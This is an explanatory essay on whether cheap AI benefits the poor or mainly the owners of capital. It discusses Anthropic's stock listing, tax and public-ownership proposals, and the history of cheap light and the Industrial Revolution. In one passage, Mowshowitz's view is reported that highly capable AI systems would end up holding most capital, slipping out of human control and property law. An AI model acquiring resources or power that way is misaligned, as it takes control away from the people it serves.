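Suppose that in an economy without wages, one family has $100,000 and another has $1 million. The first earns 10% a year and saves half of that, so its wealth grows by 5%. The second earns 12% and saves four fifths, so its wealth grows by 9.6%. After 50 years the first family has $1.1 million and the second has $98 million. The poorer family is 11 times as rich as it was, but the richer family now has 85 times as much as the poorer one, up from 10 times. A family that started with nothing still has nothing, because it had no savings to invest.

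In today's economy, all that saving would lower the return on capital and raise wages, which would benefit the family with nothing. Full automation removes this check. It also removes the usual way for a family that has spent its fortune to rebuild it, because its children cannot earn another one by working. Trammell and Patel add that people now join the rich by founding companies, which would end if AI systems did the founding and belonged to existing owners.

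The rich earn higher returns partly because they invest larger sums. Piketty found that the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones between 1980 and 2010, and argued that the larger ones could hire better managers and choose from more investments. Trammell and Patel put more weight on access to private companies. Small new companies account for a significant part of economic growth, largely by taking customers from older ones. They are usually private while they are growing this way, so only founders, early employees and large investors own them. Trammell and Patel calculate that private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now.

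They blame the growing importance of assets that outsiders find hard to value, such as unpublished technology. A pension saver cannot check whether a secret algorithm works, so small investors will pay less for a share in the company that owns it than a fund that can send experts. They expect this to get worse as technology advances, but acknowledge that it could get better if AI made such companies easier to value or made it cheaper to pool small savings.

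### Private markets and the Anthropic listing

Trammell and Patel wrote in December 2025 that the sultan of Oman could invest directly in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, but an ordinary American could not do so through a 401(k), the usual workplace pension account. Their example was out of date within six months, because SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, merged with xAI in February 2026 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) and sold shares to the public on 12 June, raising $75 billion (KEYT, *The biggest IPOs ever. And where Anthropic could land*).

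Anthropic followed on 19 November, and *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes it as the first major AI laboratory to list. It offered 980 million shares at $83 each, about $81 billion in all. That was around 5% of the company, which was valued at $1.5 trillion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*). Up to a fifth of the shares on offer were for small investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). Anyone with a brokerage account can now buy shares, and pension savers will come to own some through index funds.

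So small savers are no longer shut out of Anthropic or xAI, and they were never wholly shut out of Anthropic. Amazon and Google, whose shares are in most index funds, already had billions invested in it, according to Nolan (2026), in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*. Trammell and Patel acknowledge such indirect holdings but say these only partly reduce the exclusion.

Anthropic's stock market listing supports the argument that owners of capital received most of the growth. In May 2026, private investors valued the company at $900 billion before putting in another $65 billion, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. After its first day of trading it was worth about $1.75 trillion, at $97.17 a share. More than half of that value already existed in May, and nearly all of the increase since then went to people who owned the company before it listed. Buyers in the offer made about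 $14 billion on paper that day, less than 1% of the company's value, and at most a fifth of those gains could have gone to small investors. Anyone who bought at the opening price of $111.50 and held until the close lost 13%.

Buying shares after a company lists has often been a poor investment. Jeremy Phillips (2026) found in *Anthropic Just Finished Its First Day as a Public Company* that five of the six biggest technology listings from Facebook's onward were trading below their first-day closing price six months later. Six companies are too few to prove a rule, but this is the pattern we would expect if most of the growth comes while a company is private.

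Trammell and Patel argue that companies whose value lies in secret technology have little need for small investors' money. Anthropic is such a company, but its reason for listing fits this argument less well because its technology runs on compute. According to Ortutay, its commitments for compute and related infrastructure come to $900 billion over the coming years, and $70 billion of that falls due within 12 months. It is not profitable under standard accounting rules. These costs give it a strong reason to sell shares to as many people as possible, and other developers of frontier models face similar costs. OpenAI does not plan to list before 2027, so it will be some time before it is clear whether listing has become normal.

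The price also reflects a forecast of future profits. For shareholders to earn 5% a year on $1.75 trillion, Anthropic would eventually have to make nearly $90 billion in annual profit. If competition holds margins down, as the advocates of falling prices expect, Anthropic will not make those profits, and the shareholders will have paid for cheap AI out of their own savings. The new shareholders include pension savers, but most are from the richest tenth.

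A stock market listing lets the public buy shares in a company, but it does little to help people who can't afford them. The 42% of Americans who held no shares in 2022 were free to buy Microsoft and Google stock, but most of them presumably had no money to spare.

### How far the capital share could rise

The economist Brian Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), accepts that AI could make capital a better substitute for labour and raise capital's share of income, but disputes that the share would reach 100%. That would require either that people have no comparative advantage in any task or that capital grows faster than labour income forever.

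Investors keep adding capital only while it earns enough to cover the value their machines lose, plus a return of perhaps 3% to 5% a year for waiting. AI chips lose value quickly because better ones keep appearing, and Albrecht considers a loss of 30% a year plausible. A $100 machine would then have to earn at least $33 a year to be worth buying.

When σ is above 1, the return on capital levels off instead of falling to zero, so the outcome depends on where it levels off. Suppose σ is 2, the capital share starts at 40%, and a $100 machine initially earns $50 a year. As capital accumulates, the return falls towards $20 but never below it. If a machine has to earn $33, investment stops when capital per worker has grown about fivefold. By then the capital share is 61% and wages have risen 52%. If machines lost only 10% of their value a year, they would need to earn $13. The return would never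 fall that low, so capital would grow without limit and the labour share would shrink towards zero.

Albrecht thinks the world could spend a long time in a situation that Trammell and Patel skip over, in which labour still earns a substantial part of income and policies such as wage subsidies and training still work. He also thinks the global tax on capital that Trammell and Patel want would lower wages.

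His point about obsolescence is weaker than it looks, though, because obsolescence does not permanently limit the capital share, whether or not chips keep improving. Chips lose value because newer ones do the same work for less. If a machine that cost $100 this year costs $70 next year, the new one needs to earn only $23, and the one after that only $16, which is less than the $20 that machines continue to earn. Investment would pause for about two years and then resume. If chips stopped improving, new machines would no longer get cheaper, but old ones would also lose value more slowly.

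Diminishing returns are a better reason for doubt. Robots need land, energy and materials, and if any of these runs short, extra robots add little. Trammell and Patel think this is a long way off, since natural resources now earn only about 5% of the world's income. Even if it comes sooner, a shortage of land would mostly raise landowners' income, as in the extreme case Korinek and Stiglitz describe, and would not restore workers' share of income.

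### Whether ownership matters when there is plenty

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology business newsletter Stratechery, doubts that any of this would be a problem. He writes in *AI and the Human Condition* that if AI can do every job, everybody can have food, clothing and every service they can think of, and it may not matter who owns the robots. He thinks the worry is about envy, because people judge their lives by comparison with others.

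The ability to produce enough for everyone does not ensure that everyone gets enough. Someone with no wage, savings or public support could not pay for a robot's services even at a very low price. Zvi Mowshowitz makes this point in *Dos Capital* against people who trust markets to spread the gains, although he agrees with Thompson that inequality itself is not the main problem. He writes that a very small tax could support everybody in such a rich economy. After the ten doublings worked out above, a 1% tax would raise more than the whole economy produced at the start. The poor would then be extremely well off in absolute terms, but they would depend entirely on whoever controls the tax.

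By Mowshowitz's account, Patel replied that inequality is itself the problem, and that it would be hard to justify the heirs of today's technology billionaires owning galaxies even if everyone else had $10 million a year. Mowshowitz would happily accept that outcome. He takes more seriously the fear that great wealth turns into political power, which matters to the poor because the tax depends on politics.

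Thompson also doubts that work would disappear. In 1810, 81% of Americans worked in agriculture, and two centuries later 1% did, while people moved into jobs that nobody had imagined. He expects people to still want things from other people, such as conversation, art and company, and to pay more for them as machine-made goods become common.

This is an objection to the premise of full automation. If households spend a fifth of their income on things that only another person can provide, up to a fifth of all income goes to people for their work, however many robots there are. Trammell and Patel reply in a footnote that machines don't have to take every job, as long as people regard the machine's version as a fair substitute and don't shift their spending to the human version as the machine's gets cheaper. Nobody can measure today how consumers will feel about the machine versions. Past experience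 supports Thompson, since spending did shift to labour-intensive services as food and manufactured goods became cheap, but most of those services had no machine alternative.

Mowshowitz agrees that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, and calls it "basic math". He objects to their unstated premises that people survive and stay in control, that people rather than AI systems own most of the capital, and that the law protects property claims of any size indefinitely. He thinks AI systems able to do all work would soon manage investments better than people and end up with the capital. Thompson likewise finds it odd that such powerful AI would still operate under the property law of 2025. If either is right, shares bought today offer much less protection than Trammell and Patel suppose, and rich and poor might end up in a similar position.

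### What applies to AI today

Trammell and Patel predict that labour's share of income will disappear, that the gap between savers and spenders will widen endlessly, and that poor countries will stop catching up with rich ones. These predictions depend little on AI being cheap, but they all require machines that replace labour throughout the economy. The AI of 2026 can do many office tasks and much programming and research, but employers still need people for most jobs.

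Owners of capital can gain disproportionately without full automation. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2021) find in *Uneven growth*, a Bank of England working paper, that automation raises income and wealth inequality by increasing the return on wealth. In their model, families sometimes lose everything they own and start again with only their wages. When automation increases the demand for capital, savings therefore do not grow fast enough to bring the return back to its old level.

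That undercuts part of the optimistic case. The 17% raise in the textbook example depended on the return on capital falling all the way back to its original level. If the return settled 5% higher than before (at 8.4% instead of 8%, for example), pay would rise by about 13.5%. Workers would still be better off, though by somewhat less, and the owners of the existing capital would keep a permanent gain.

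The effect on inequality also depends on whose work AI takes over. Earlier waves of automation widened the gaps in both wages and wealth. *AI Adoption and Inequality* (2025), an International Monetary Fund paper that applies a task-based model to household data, finds that AI could narrow the wage gap because it can displace highly paid workers. But AI also seems to make many highly paid workers more productive, and they have more savings with which to profit from higher returns on capital. A lawyer whose fees fall, for example, may recover part of the loss through investments. Low-paid workers, such as cleaners, gain nothing from a narrower wage gap unless their own pay rises.

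## The case that public policy decides, and the policies proposed

People who think policy decides the outcome agree with much of both earlier cases. They expect cheap AI to make countries richer, and many accept that markets alone could give most of the gain to owners. But governments can tax owners and spend the money on anyone they choose, so they think politics determines who benefits, even though technology determines how large the gains are. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson interpret the history of earlier technologies in a similar way.

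In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner point out that the U.S. Congress reduced inequality by expanding public health insurance and tax credits, then increased it with the tax cuts of 2017 and 2025 and the benefit cuts of 2025.

### Supporting people without jobs

In *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state* (The Argument, March 2026), Bruenig argues that governments need no new ideas to share the gains from AI. Most Americans already have no job at any given time, because they are children, pensioners, full-time carers or people between jobs, and Americans go from having a job to not having one more than 60 million times a year. Countries already support them with pensions, unemployment benefits, schools and public health care. Bruenig would make these programmes more generous and stop tying them to work, and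 would limit the concentration of wealth through public ownership and targeted taxes on companies.

American programmes fall far short of that standard. A laid-off worker generally gets about half their old wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks, according to Dynan and colleagues. A clerk who earned $40,000 a year would get about $10,000 in all. Some people who lost their jobs to foreign trade could also get wage insurance, which paid workers aged 50 or over half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. A clerk who went from $40,000 to $30,000 would have received $5,000 a year. Congress let the scheme lapse in 2022. In its *Economic Policy Framework*, Anthropic (2026) recommends wage insurance for all displaced workers, though it notes that studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging than those in the United States.

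Bruenig shows that a rich country can support many people without jobs, but much of that support comes from relatives' wages. The state pays for a child's school, while the parents pay for food and rent. If both parents lose their jobs for good, the state has to support three people where it used to educate one, and it collects less tax. The welfare state would therefore need a way to raise much more money.

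### Whether growth would pay for it

Tabarrok (2026), an economist at George Mason University, argues in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* that growth would make it affordable to compensate workers who lose income to AI. He uses the most extreme scenario in the Anthropic Institute's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. In that scenario, workers as a group earn about as much in 2030 as they would have without AI, because they get a smaller share of a much larger economy. But people in office and professional jobs earn less, and restoring their pay would cost about 9% of GDP. Korinek and colleagues, who built the scenario, think compensation on that scale has no precedent.

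Tabarrok thinks they are too pessimistic. Over ten years, much of the adjustment would happen as older accountants retired and young people trained as nurses, so fewer people would need compensation. The government could also shift taxes from work to spending. Suppose labour's share of income is 45%, and the government cuts taxes on wages by 5% of GDP and raises the same amount from a tax on consumption. Tabarrok assumes that workers' share of spending equals their share of income, so they pay 45% of the new tax and owners of capital pay the other 55%. Workers gain 55% of 5%, or 2.75% of GDP, with no increase in total tax revenue.

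The poorest workers would gain less than that average because they spend everything they earn. If consumption is about two thirds of GDP, the new tax would have to be about 7.5%, while the tax on wages would fall by about 11 percentage points. Someone earning $15,000 a year could then buy about $600 more, but someone living on $15,000 of benefits could buy about $1,050 less unless the benefits rose with prices. Tabarrok accepts that unemployed workers would still need payments.

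He also offers two precedents. US unemployment benefits reached about 2.5% of GDP in 2020, and Britain paid slaveowners roughly 5% of GDP in a single settlement after abolition. Governments can evidently find a lot of money quickly, but both sums are well below 9%, and neither was a permanent annual cost. The British settlement is also weak evidence that a government would compensate clerks, because the money went to property owners with allies in Parliament, while the people they had enslaved received nothing.

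Growth helps the budget less when the extra income goes to capital owners. Dynan and colleagues examined four scenarios for the US federal budget. In the most extreme, GDP is 35% higher after 30 years than it would have been without AI, and all of the extra income goes to capital owners in the richest fifth. Official projections imply that federal debt will rise from 101% of GDP to 175%. In this scenario it would be 49 percentage points lower than that, but still higher than today.

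The reason is that the government taxes capital lightly. Dynan and colleagues assume a rate of about 15% on the new capital income, compared with an average of 25.9% on the income of the richest fifth. If the richest fifth earned the extra income as a mixture of pay and profit, taxed at the higher rate, debt would fall by 94 points instead of 49.

Much of the improvement also comes from the government spending less relative to GDP. In the mildest scenario, where debt falls by 39 points, lower spending accounts for 30 of them. For example, pensions already in payment rise with prices, not wages, so retired people fall behind as everyone else gets richer. If Congress wanted poor and retired people to share in the growth, it would have to give up part of the saving.

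### Taxing spending instead of work

The shift that Tabarrok suggests may become unavoidable if the labour share falls far enough. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most that a government could raise by taxing wages. A higher rate brings in more from each hour of work but also discourages people from working. In their model,

largest possible revenue as a share of output = labour share ÷ (1 + ε × labour share),

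where ε measures how strongly people respond. If ε is 0.5, a 1% cut in take-home pay reduces the amount of work by about 0.5%. That value gives these results:

| Labour share | Tax rate that raises the most | Revenue as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 46% |
| 45% | 82% | 37% |
| 20% | 91% | 18% |
| 4% | 98% | 4% |

All levels of American government collect about 25% of GDP in tax. If the labour share fell to 20%, even a 91% tax on wages would not raise that much.

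Korinek and Lockwood would rely on consumption taxes instead. A tax on spending applies to money from any source, including dividends and old fortunes, and it does not penalise saving, because people pay the same rate whether they spend now or later. They calculate that a tax of about 37.5% on all consumption could replace every existing American tax. A flat consumption tax takes a larger share of income from poor people, who save little, so Korinek and Lockwood combine it with an equal payment to everyone.

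US output is about $90,000 per person, and about two thirds of that is consumed. A 10% consumption tax with no exemptions would fund a payment of about $6,000 a year to each person. Someone who spends $15,000 would pay $1,500 in tax and end up $4,500 ahead, while someone who spends $200,000 would end up $14,000 behind. The real amounts would be smaller, because some spending is hard to tax and some people would evade the tax. Pensioners would also be taxed when they spent savings on which they had already paid income tax.

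The same logic applies to proposals for taxing AI itself. Korinek and Lockwood would tax a household's chatbot subscription like any other purchase, but not the AI that a bakery uses for its accounts or the chips in a data centre, because taxing those would discourage investment. They would leave taxes on compute until a later stage, in which AI systems use most of what they produce for purposes of their own. In their simplest model, people should then take about 4% of the AI systems' capital each year.

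### Taxing wealth and inheritances

Trammell and Patel recognise the advantages of a flat consumption tax but object that it would let ownership become ever more concentrated. They want a progressive tax on capital instead. In the earlier example of two families with $1 million and $100,000, a tax of about 4.2% a year on the richer family's wealth would keep the ratio at ten to one if neither family changed its habits. The tax would raise about $46,000 in the first year, which the government could give to a family that owned nothing.

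The tax would probably change the families' habits. Trammell and Patel expect it to reduce saving, which they think would do more damage under full automation than today because growth would then depend on saving. They would accept that damage because they see essentially no other way to limit inequality.

Trammell and Patel think taxes on large inheritances would do less harm. People generally care less about what they leave to their heirs than about their own future spending, and about half of what they leave is money they would have used if they had lived longer. Trammell and Patel would use the revenue to top up small inheritances, perhaps with a payment for every baby.

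In May 2026 the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman backed a more modest proposal, a California tax of 5% of billionaires' wealth, spread over five years. Dynan and colleagues report that, by the estimates Saez and Zucman used, the state's billionaires were paying 0.2% of their wealth a year in individual income tax. It's unclear whether the US Constitution allows a federal wealth tax. Raising the top rates of income and corporate tax would avoid that problem, and so would ending the rule that frees heirs from tax on gains made before they inherited.

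### Public shares in AI companies

A government could also own part of the AI companies and pay the public a dividend. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act in June 2026 to do this. According to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026), the largest AI companies would pay a one-time tax of 50% of their stock into a public fund. Sanders also wants the fund to pay for housing and other public needs, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

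*US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (McNeal, 2026) reports an estimate that the fund would be worth about $7 trillion and that an initial 5% dividend would give everyone in the country $1,000 a year. A two-person household living on $1,000 a month would get $2,000 a year, raising its income by a sixth. That is far more than poor households would get through the few shares they own now.

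The companies may not pay dividends that large, though, since Anthropic, for one, does not yet make an accounting profit. If the fund sold 5% of its remaining shares every year to make the payments, it would have about 60% of them left after ten years, and the payments would fall unless share prices kept rising.

The companies and their shareholders could also challenge the transfer in court, according to a Congressional Research Service report covered in IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026). The government would get voting rights and board seats, so it would be regulating companies it partly owned. In theory a one-off tax on existing wealth does little damage, because the investment has already been made, but Korinek and Lockwood warn that people may see it as expropriation and expect the government to do it again. Founders of new AI companies would then have a reason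 to start them elsewhere.

Buying shares at the market price would avoid these problems but redistribute much less. Suppose the government borrowed $1 trillion at 4% and earned 7% on shares. The profit would be $30 billion a year, or less than $90 per person, and the government would lose money whenever shares returned less than 4%. Dynan and colleagues suggest starting with modest purchases anyway, so that a fund already exists if capital's share of income rises sharply. The fund would then have to choose whether to invest in private companies, where much of the growth happens but losses can be large.

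President Trump has also expressed interest in public stakes, according to PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026), and has discussed the idea with the industry, but nobody had published details by July. Sanders's fund was still a bill when the Congressional Research Service reviewed it in August.

Individual accounts are further along because the federal government already opens investment accounts for newborns. Anthropic wants to make these accounts permanent, allow companies to contribute AI shares, and extend them to adults, starting with young workers and people in occupations exposed to AI. An account that starts with $1,000 at birth and grows by 5% a year after inflation would be worth about $2,400 at 18. A 45-year-old clerk who got $1,000 and lost their job a year later would have little more than $1,000. Anthropic acknowledges that the accounts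 grow too slowly to help with near-term job losses.

Anthropic recommends the accounts now, while unemployment is around 5%, and longer unemployment benefits if it reaches about 10%. If unemployment passes historical peaks, the company says that new taxes on capital gains, consumption and AI use, a public wealth fund and a basic income might become necessary. It says it will pay its "fair share" but does not yet advocate any of those taxes. OpenAI has also published proposals. According to Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, the two companies' memos include shorter working weeks, public wealth funds and a modernised tax system.

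### Cash, compute or a job

A universal basic income would pay everyone the same amount regardless of work or need. Dynan and colleagues calculate that paying each person $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as the federal government now spends on everything except defence and interest. That cost is roughly a sixth of American GDP.

In the extreme scenario, GDP after ten years is 9% higher than it would have been, so even taking all of the extra income would pay for only a little over half of such a basic income. After 30 years, when GDP is 35% higher, taking just under half would be enough. A country could therefore afford a basic income after a long AI boom, but probably not when the first workers lost their jobs. Cutting existing benefits to pay for it would hurt many of the poorest, because it would move money from children, pensioners and disabled people to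 people who are better able to support themselves.

Universal basic compute would give people an allotment of AI capacity instead of money, an idea close to Altman's "compute budget". A poor household is at least as well off with $1,000 in cash as with $1,000 of compute it cannot resell, since it can spend the cash on AI if it wants to. Few households would want that much, since half of American chatbot users value a year's access at about $132 or less. If households could sell their allotments, the compute would work like cash but be less convenient.

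How the government defined the allotment would also matter. If each person got a fixed amount of computation, and chips kept doing 1.4 times as much per dollar each year, an allotment that sold for $1,000 today would sell for about $190 in five years, although better models would let its owner do more with it. If everyone instead got a fixed share of the country's AI capacity, the allotment would grow with the industry, much like a public wealth fund that paid dividends in compute.

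Compute could be the better choice in two situations. If demand pushed up the price of AI, an allotment would protect people who needed it, such as a tenant in a dispute with a well-equipped landlord. And if a data centre had idle capacity at night, giving it away would cost little more than the electricity. In either case, the compute would not help much with rent or food.

*Will the AI Economy Have a Middle Class?* (Girishankar, 2026), written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, proposes an "AI Homestead" policy. Communities would get access to compute, and people would get training and help with moving for work and starting businesses. The policy would also treat data as an asset. This combination is more promising than compute alone, because someone who wants to earn money with AI also needs skills and customers. But the policy is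 designed to help the middle class build wealth, and it would do little for people who are too ill or too old to work.

The former White House adviser Gene Sperling objects to equal payments of any kind. In *On AI* (2026), he argues that they ignore the dignity and social contact that people get from work, and that they would use up money that governments could spend on creating jobs. Full employment also raises wages, since employers have to compete for workers. During the Depression, President Roosevelt's aides told him that sending cheques to the unemployed could cost much less than employing them, but he chose to employ them.

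Public opinion supports Sperling. Bruenig reports a Blue Rose Research poll in which 54% of Americans wanted the government to respond to AI unemployment by creating good jobs, while 17% preferred direct income support. Care work would be the most practical source of public jobs, because many people need care they cannot afford, and some of the work takes little training or equipment. But public jobs cannot replace cash for people who cannot work, and paying people to do work that machines do better would become harder to justify as AI improved.

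### If capital moves abroad

An owner who faces a high tax in one country can invest in another. Trammell and Patel expect this to get easier for three reasons. First, the faster capital grows, the faster it can move. If an investor has equal amounts in two countries and puts all new investment into the one with lower taxes, that country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about a decade at a 5% return, but in less than a year at a 100% return. Second, robot factories that need no skilled workers could go almost anywhere. Third, owners might eventually put machines in international waters or in space, where no government could tax them.

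Trammell and Patel conclude that governments would have to agree on a global tax, but they are not optimistic. Today other countries can punish a tax haven without much harm to their own economies, because the haven's economy is small. In an automated world, the country that attracted the most capital might outgrow all the others and ignore their sanctions. Trammell and Patel have only a "tenuous hope" that AI will help governments monitor one another and keep their promises.

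Consumption taxes and public ownership are better answers to tax avoidance in the near future. Governments collect consumption taxes where people live, so a shareholder in Ohio who moves a data centre to Norway still pays tax on purchases in Ohio. Very rich people can move too, but most people move less easily than their money. Public ownership also makes avoidance harder, as Dynan and colleagues note, because companies avoid tax to pay their owners more, and the public would be one of those owners.

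Land and minerals can't move to avoid a tax, but a tax on natural resources could raise at most about 5% of the world's income, which is what their owners earn. As long as factories need skilled workers, as most still do, a country can tax capital somewhat more heavily than its neighbours without losing all of it.

### If workers lose their leverage

All of these policies need political support. Some economists and political scientists think democracy spread because industry needed large numbers of workers who could organise and strike. If owners no longer need workers, those workers may lose the power to make owners share the gains. According to The New Republic's *Who Should Own the Robots?*, displacement by AI will make organising workers both harder and more necessary.

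Trammell and Patel reply that people also get power from their ability to do damage, and that a society could deliberately keep some of that power widely spread. They compare it to exercise, which people once got from physical work and now get at the gym. This is not reassuring, since a threat of violence could just as easily lead the owners to build a stronger police force. Their other reply, that redistribution will become easier as long as democracy lasts, is more convincing. They expect this because governments will no longer have to worry that high taxes discourage hard work, and because voters see inherited wealth as less deserved than high pay.

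American pensioners are an encouraging example because most of them have no job from which to strike, yet Social Security and Medicare, their pension and health programmes, have stronger political protection than other federal benefits. Pensioners' votes may be enough to secure that protection, but Dynan and colleagues attribute it partly to a belief that retired people earned these benefits by working. Voters may be less generous to people who have never had a job, which is one reason Sperling wants public programmes to reward work and other contributions such as caring for relatives.

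Others want to act while workers still have leverage. Representative Greg Casar, who proposes taxing AI to pay for jobs, argues in The American Prospect that AI companies are already spending hundreds of millions of dollars on elections and will only become more powerful. Dynan and colleagues warn that waiting for proof could make some policies infeasible. They suggest laws with automatic triggers, which could, for example, start share purchases when the capital share passes a set level. A later Congress could repeal a trigger but would have to do so openly.

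In *Empowering American Workers in the Age of AI*, Ramamurti suggests letting workers bargain with employers across a whole industry over how companies use AI, with California's Fast Food Council as a precedent. This would help low-paid workers in companies without a union. It would do less for people who had already lost their jobs or whose industry could run without workers.

### If the poorest live in other countries

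Nearly all of these schemes would pay only the residents of one rich country. Sanders's fund would start by distributing about $350 billion a year. Shared among the roughly 800 million people who live on less than $3 a day, that would come to about $440 each, or $1.20 a day. These people do not vote in American elections, but the money would help many of them more than an extra $1,000 a year would help almost any American.

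Their own governments have much less to redistribute. Anthropic notes that only 52% of the world's people have any kind of social protection, and that many countries could not expand their existing systems quickly. It wants governments to invest now in identity and payment systems that could deliver help, and says the principles of its plan apply worldwide. But it wrote its recommendations for the United States, and governments that build payment systems would still need money to send through them.

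A poor country can use its existing sales taxes to tax AI services that its residents buy from abroad. Residents would bear some of that tax, and the foreign company would keep most of its profit. Trammell and Patel think redistribution between countries would become more valuable under full automation, but they consider it even less likely than a global tax on capital.

Even a limited version could help the poorest a great deal. If a tax collected all of the world's income from natural resources and the money were shared equally, each person would receive roughly $700 a year, or nearly $2 a day. The tax would do little to stop fortunes from growing. Governments would also have to agree to give up income that now goes to their own citizens and companies, and the largest owners would have the most to lose.

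## What earlier cheap technologies did for the poor

All three sides of this argument appeal to history. People who trust falling prices to help the poor cite electric light, which went from a luxury to an everyday good. People who worry about ownership cite the British factories of the early nineteenth century, and people who put policy first cite the laws and public programmes that accompanied the technologies that helped the poor. Most of these technologies got cheaper much more slowly than AI has, and some took decades to reach poor households after their prices started to fall.

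### The price of light

In the 1990s Nordhaus, who also estimated how little innovators keep, lit a wood fire and a Roman oil lamp and measured their glow with a light meter, according to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*. He wanted to compare how long people had to work for the same amount of light at different times. HumanProgress, a website about living standards, gives his results for 1,000 lumen-hours, which a modern bulb produces in a little under an hour:

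| Date | Working time needed |
|---|---|
| Stone Age (wood fire) | 58 hours |
| 1800 | 5.4 hours |
| 1900 | 13 minutes |
| 1992 | less than half a second |

The price of light, measured in working time, fell about 25-fold in the nineteenth century and about 1,800-fold between 1900 and 1992. If AI of a fixed ability gets five times cheaper every year, its price falls 25-fold in two years. Official inflation statistics missed much of the fall in the cost of light because it is hard to compare prices when one product replaces another. Judging the cost of AI by the price of a token raises a similar problem.

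The working time needed to buy light falls when light gets cheaper, but also when pay rises. Fouquet and Pearson (2012) estimate in *The Long Run Demand for Lighting* that the price alone, after inflation, fell 3,000-fold in Britain between 1800 and 2000. According to their earlier paper, *Seven centuries of energy services*, the average person used 6,500 times as much light in 2000 as in 1800. Spending on light per person therefore roughly doubled, while income rose 15-fold.

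Poor households got cheap light late. By 1826 every British town with more than 10,000 people had a gas company, but many households could not afford the pipes to connect their homes until the 1890s, when companies introduced coin-operated meters. The poor benefited sooner from kerosene, which became available in the mid-nineteenth century. A kerosene lamp cost little, and its light was cheaper than candlelight from the start. Fouquet and Pearson find that demand was most sensitive to price in the late nineteenth century, when a 10% price cut led people to use up to 17% more light. Many of them had presumably been sitting in the dark because they could not afford light.

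### Britain's Industrial Revolution

Cheap light put few people out of work. The cotton industry employed far more people, and machines took over its two main jobs one after the other.

*Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) reports that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took over 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s, 2,000 hours by 1780 and 300 by about 1795. The cheap yarn still had to be woven by hand, which weavers did at home. Many former spinners took up weaving, and weavers' pay rose. By one account, a weaver in those years earned 40 shillings (480 old pence) for a four-day week.

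Handloom weavers became much poorer after 1800. Their average weekly pay fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820 and 75 in 1830, while factory workers' pay stayed at around 120 pence until 1820. A parliamentary committee calculated that a weaver's weekly earnings could buy 281 pounds of food around 1800 but only 103 pounds by 1818–1825, averaging over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. Even so, the number of handloom weavers grew from 184,000 in 1806 to 240,000 in 1820.

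Acemoglu and Johnson blame the power loom, but it can't explain all of the early fall in hand weavers' pay. Britain had only about 14,000 power looms in 1820, and in the first decade of the century they were hardly faster than a hand weaver. Weaving was easy to learn and there were few other jobs, so people kept joining the trade even as its pay fell. By the mid-1820s a power loom was up to 7.5 times as fast as a handloom, and hand weavers' pay could not recover.

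Economists disagree more about the average British worker. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, named the period of stagnant wages after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in the 1840s. Allen finds that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 and real wages by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and wages by 123%. His annual growth rates show when the change came:

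| Period | Output per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

By these figures, someone who started work at 15 in 1800 was 45 before average pay began to rise.

In Allen's explanation, investment raised pay, but slowly. New machines made capital more valuable, so the rate of profit rose from about 10% to over 20%. In his model only property owners save, so the money for new machines had to come from those profits, and it took decades to accumulate. Once there was enough capital to go with the new technology, wages grew in line with productivity. But the profit rate was still above its old level when the First World War began, so owners kept much of their gain even after workers began to share in the growth.

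Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, thinks the pause in wage growth was much milder. In newer data, output per worker rose by 38% between 1780 and 1840. Estimates of wage growth over those years range from 12% to 46.5%, though Crafts prefers the lower ones. Allen estimates that labour's share of income fell from 56% in 1800 to 44% in 1860, while Crafts estimates that it rose to 60%. In Crafts's account, profits grew at the expense of landowners' rents.

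Much of the disagreement is about which prices to use. Suppose a mill pays a worker £20 a year, the price of cloth halves, and the worker makes twice as much cloth. The mill's revenue and the worker's share of it stay the same. But if the worker spends most of the £20 on bread, and the price of bread hasn't changed, the worker is hardly better off. Crafts measures labour's share using the prices of what Britain produced, and living standards using the prices of what workers bought. Cotton became much cheaper, but food did not. Britain also exported so much cloth that part of the saving went to foreign customers. So both economists agree that workers' living standards grew slowly. Crafts adds that population growth as fast as Britain's would have cut wages by about a quarter in earlier centuries.

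Acemoglu and Johnson give two other reasons for the delay. Machines that replace workers can raise output per worker without making an extra worker more valuable to an employer, so pay rises only if new kinds of jobs appear or other industries hire more people. Few new kinds of jobs appeared before the railways of the 1830s. Workers also had little power, since fewer than 10% of men could vote before 1832 and the law stopped them from bargaining together. In *Power and Progress* (2023), they argue that societies choose which technologies to develop, and that powerful people usually choose the ones that benefit themselves.

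Critics have questioned several parts of this argument. A review from the Cato Institute cites the historian Emma Griffin, who thinks ordinary workers gained early on because industry gave them steady jobs. The economics blogger Noah Smith, in *Book review* (Noahpinion), doubts that anyone needs to steer innovation away from automation. Caprettini (2023), in a review of *Power and Progress*, likes the idea that several technological paths are possible but says the book has too few examples of paths that societies did not take.

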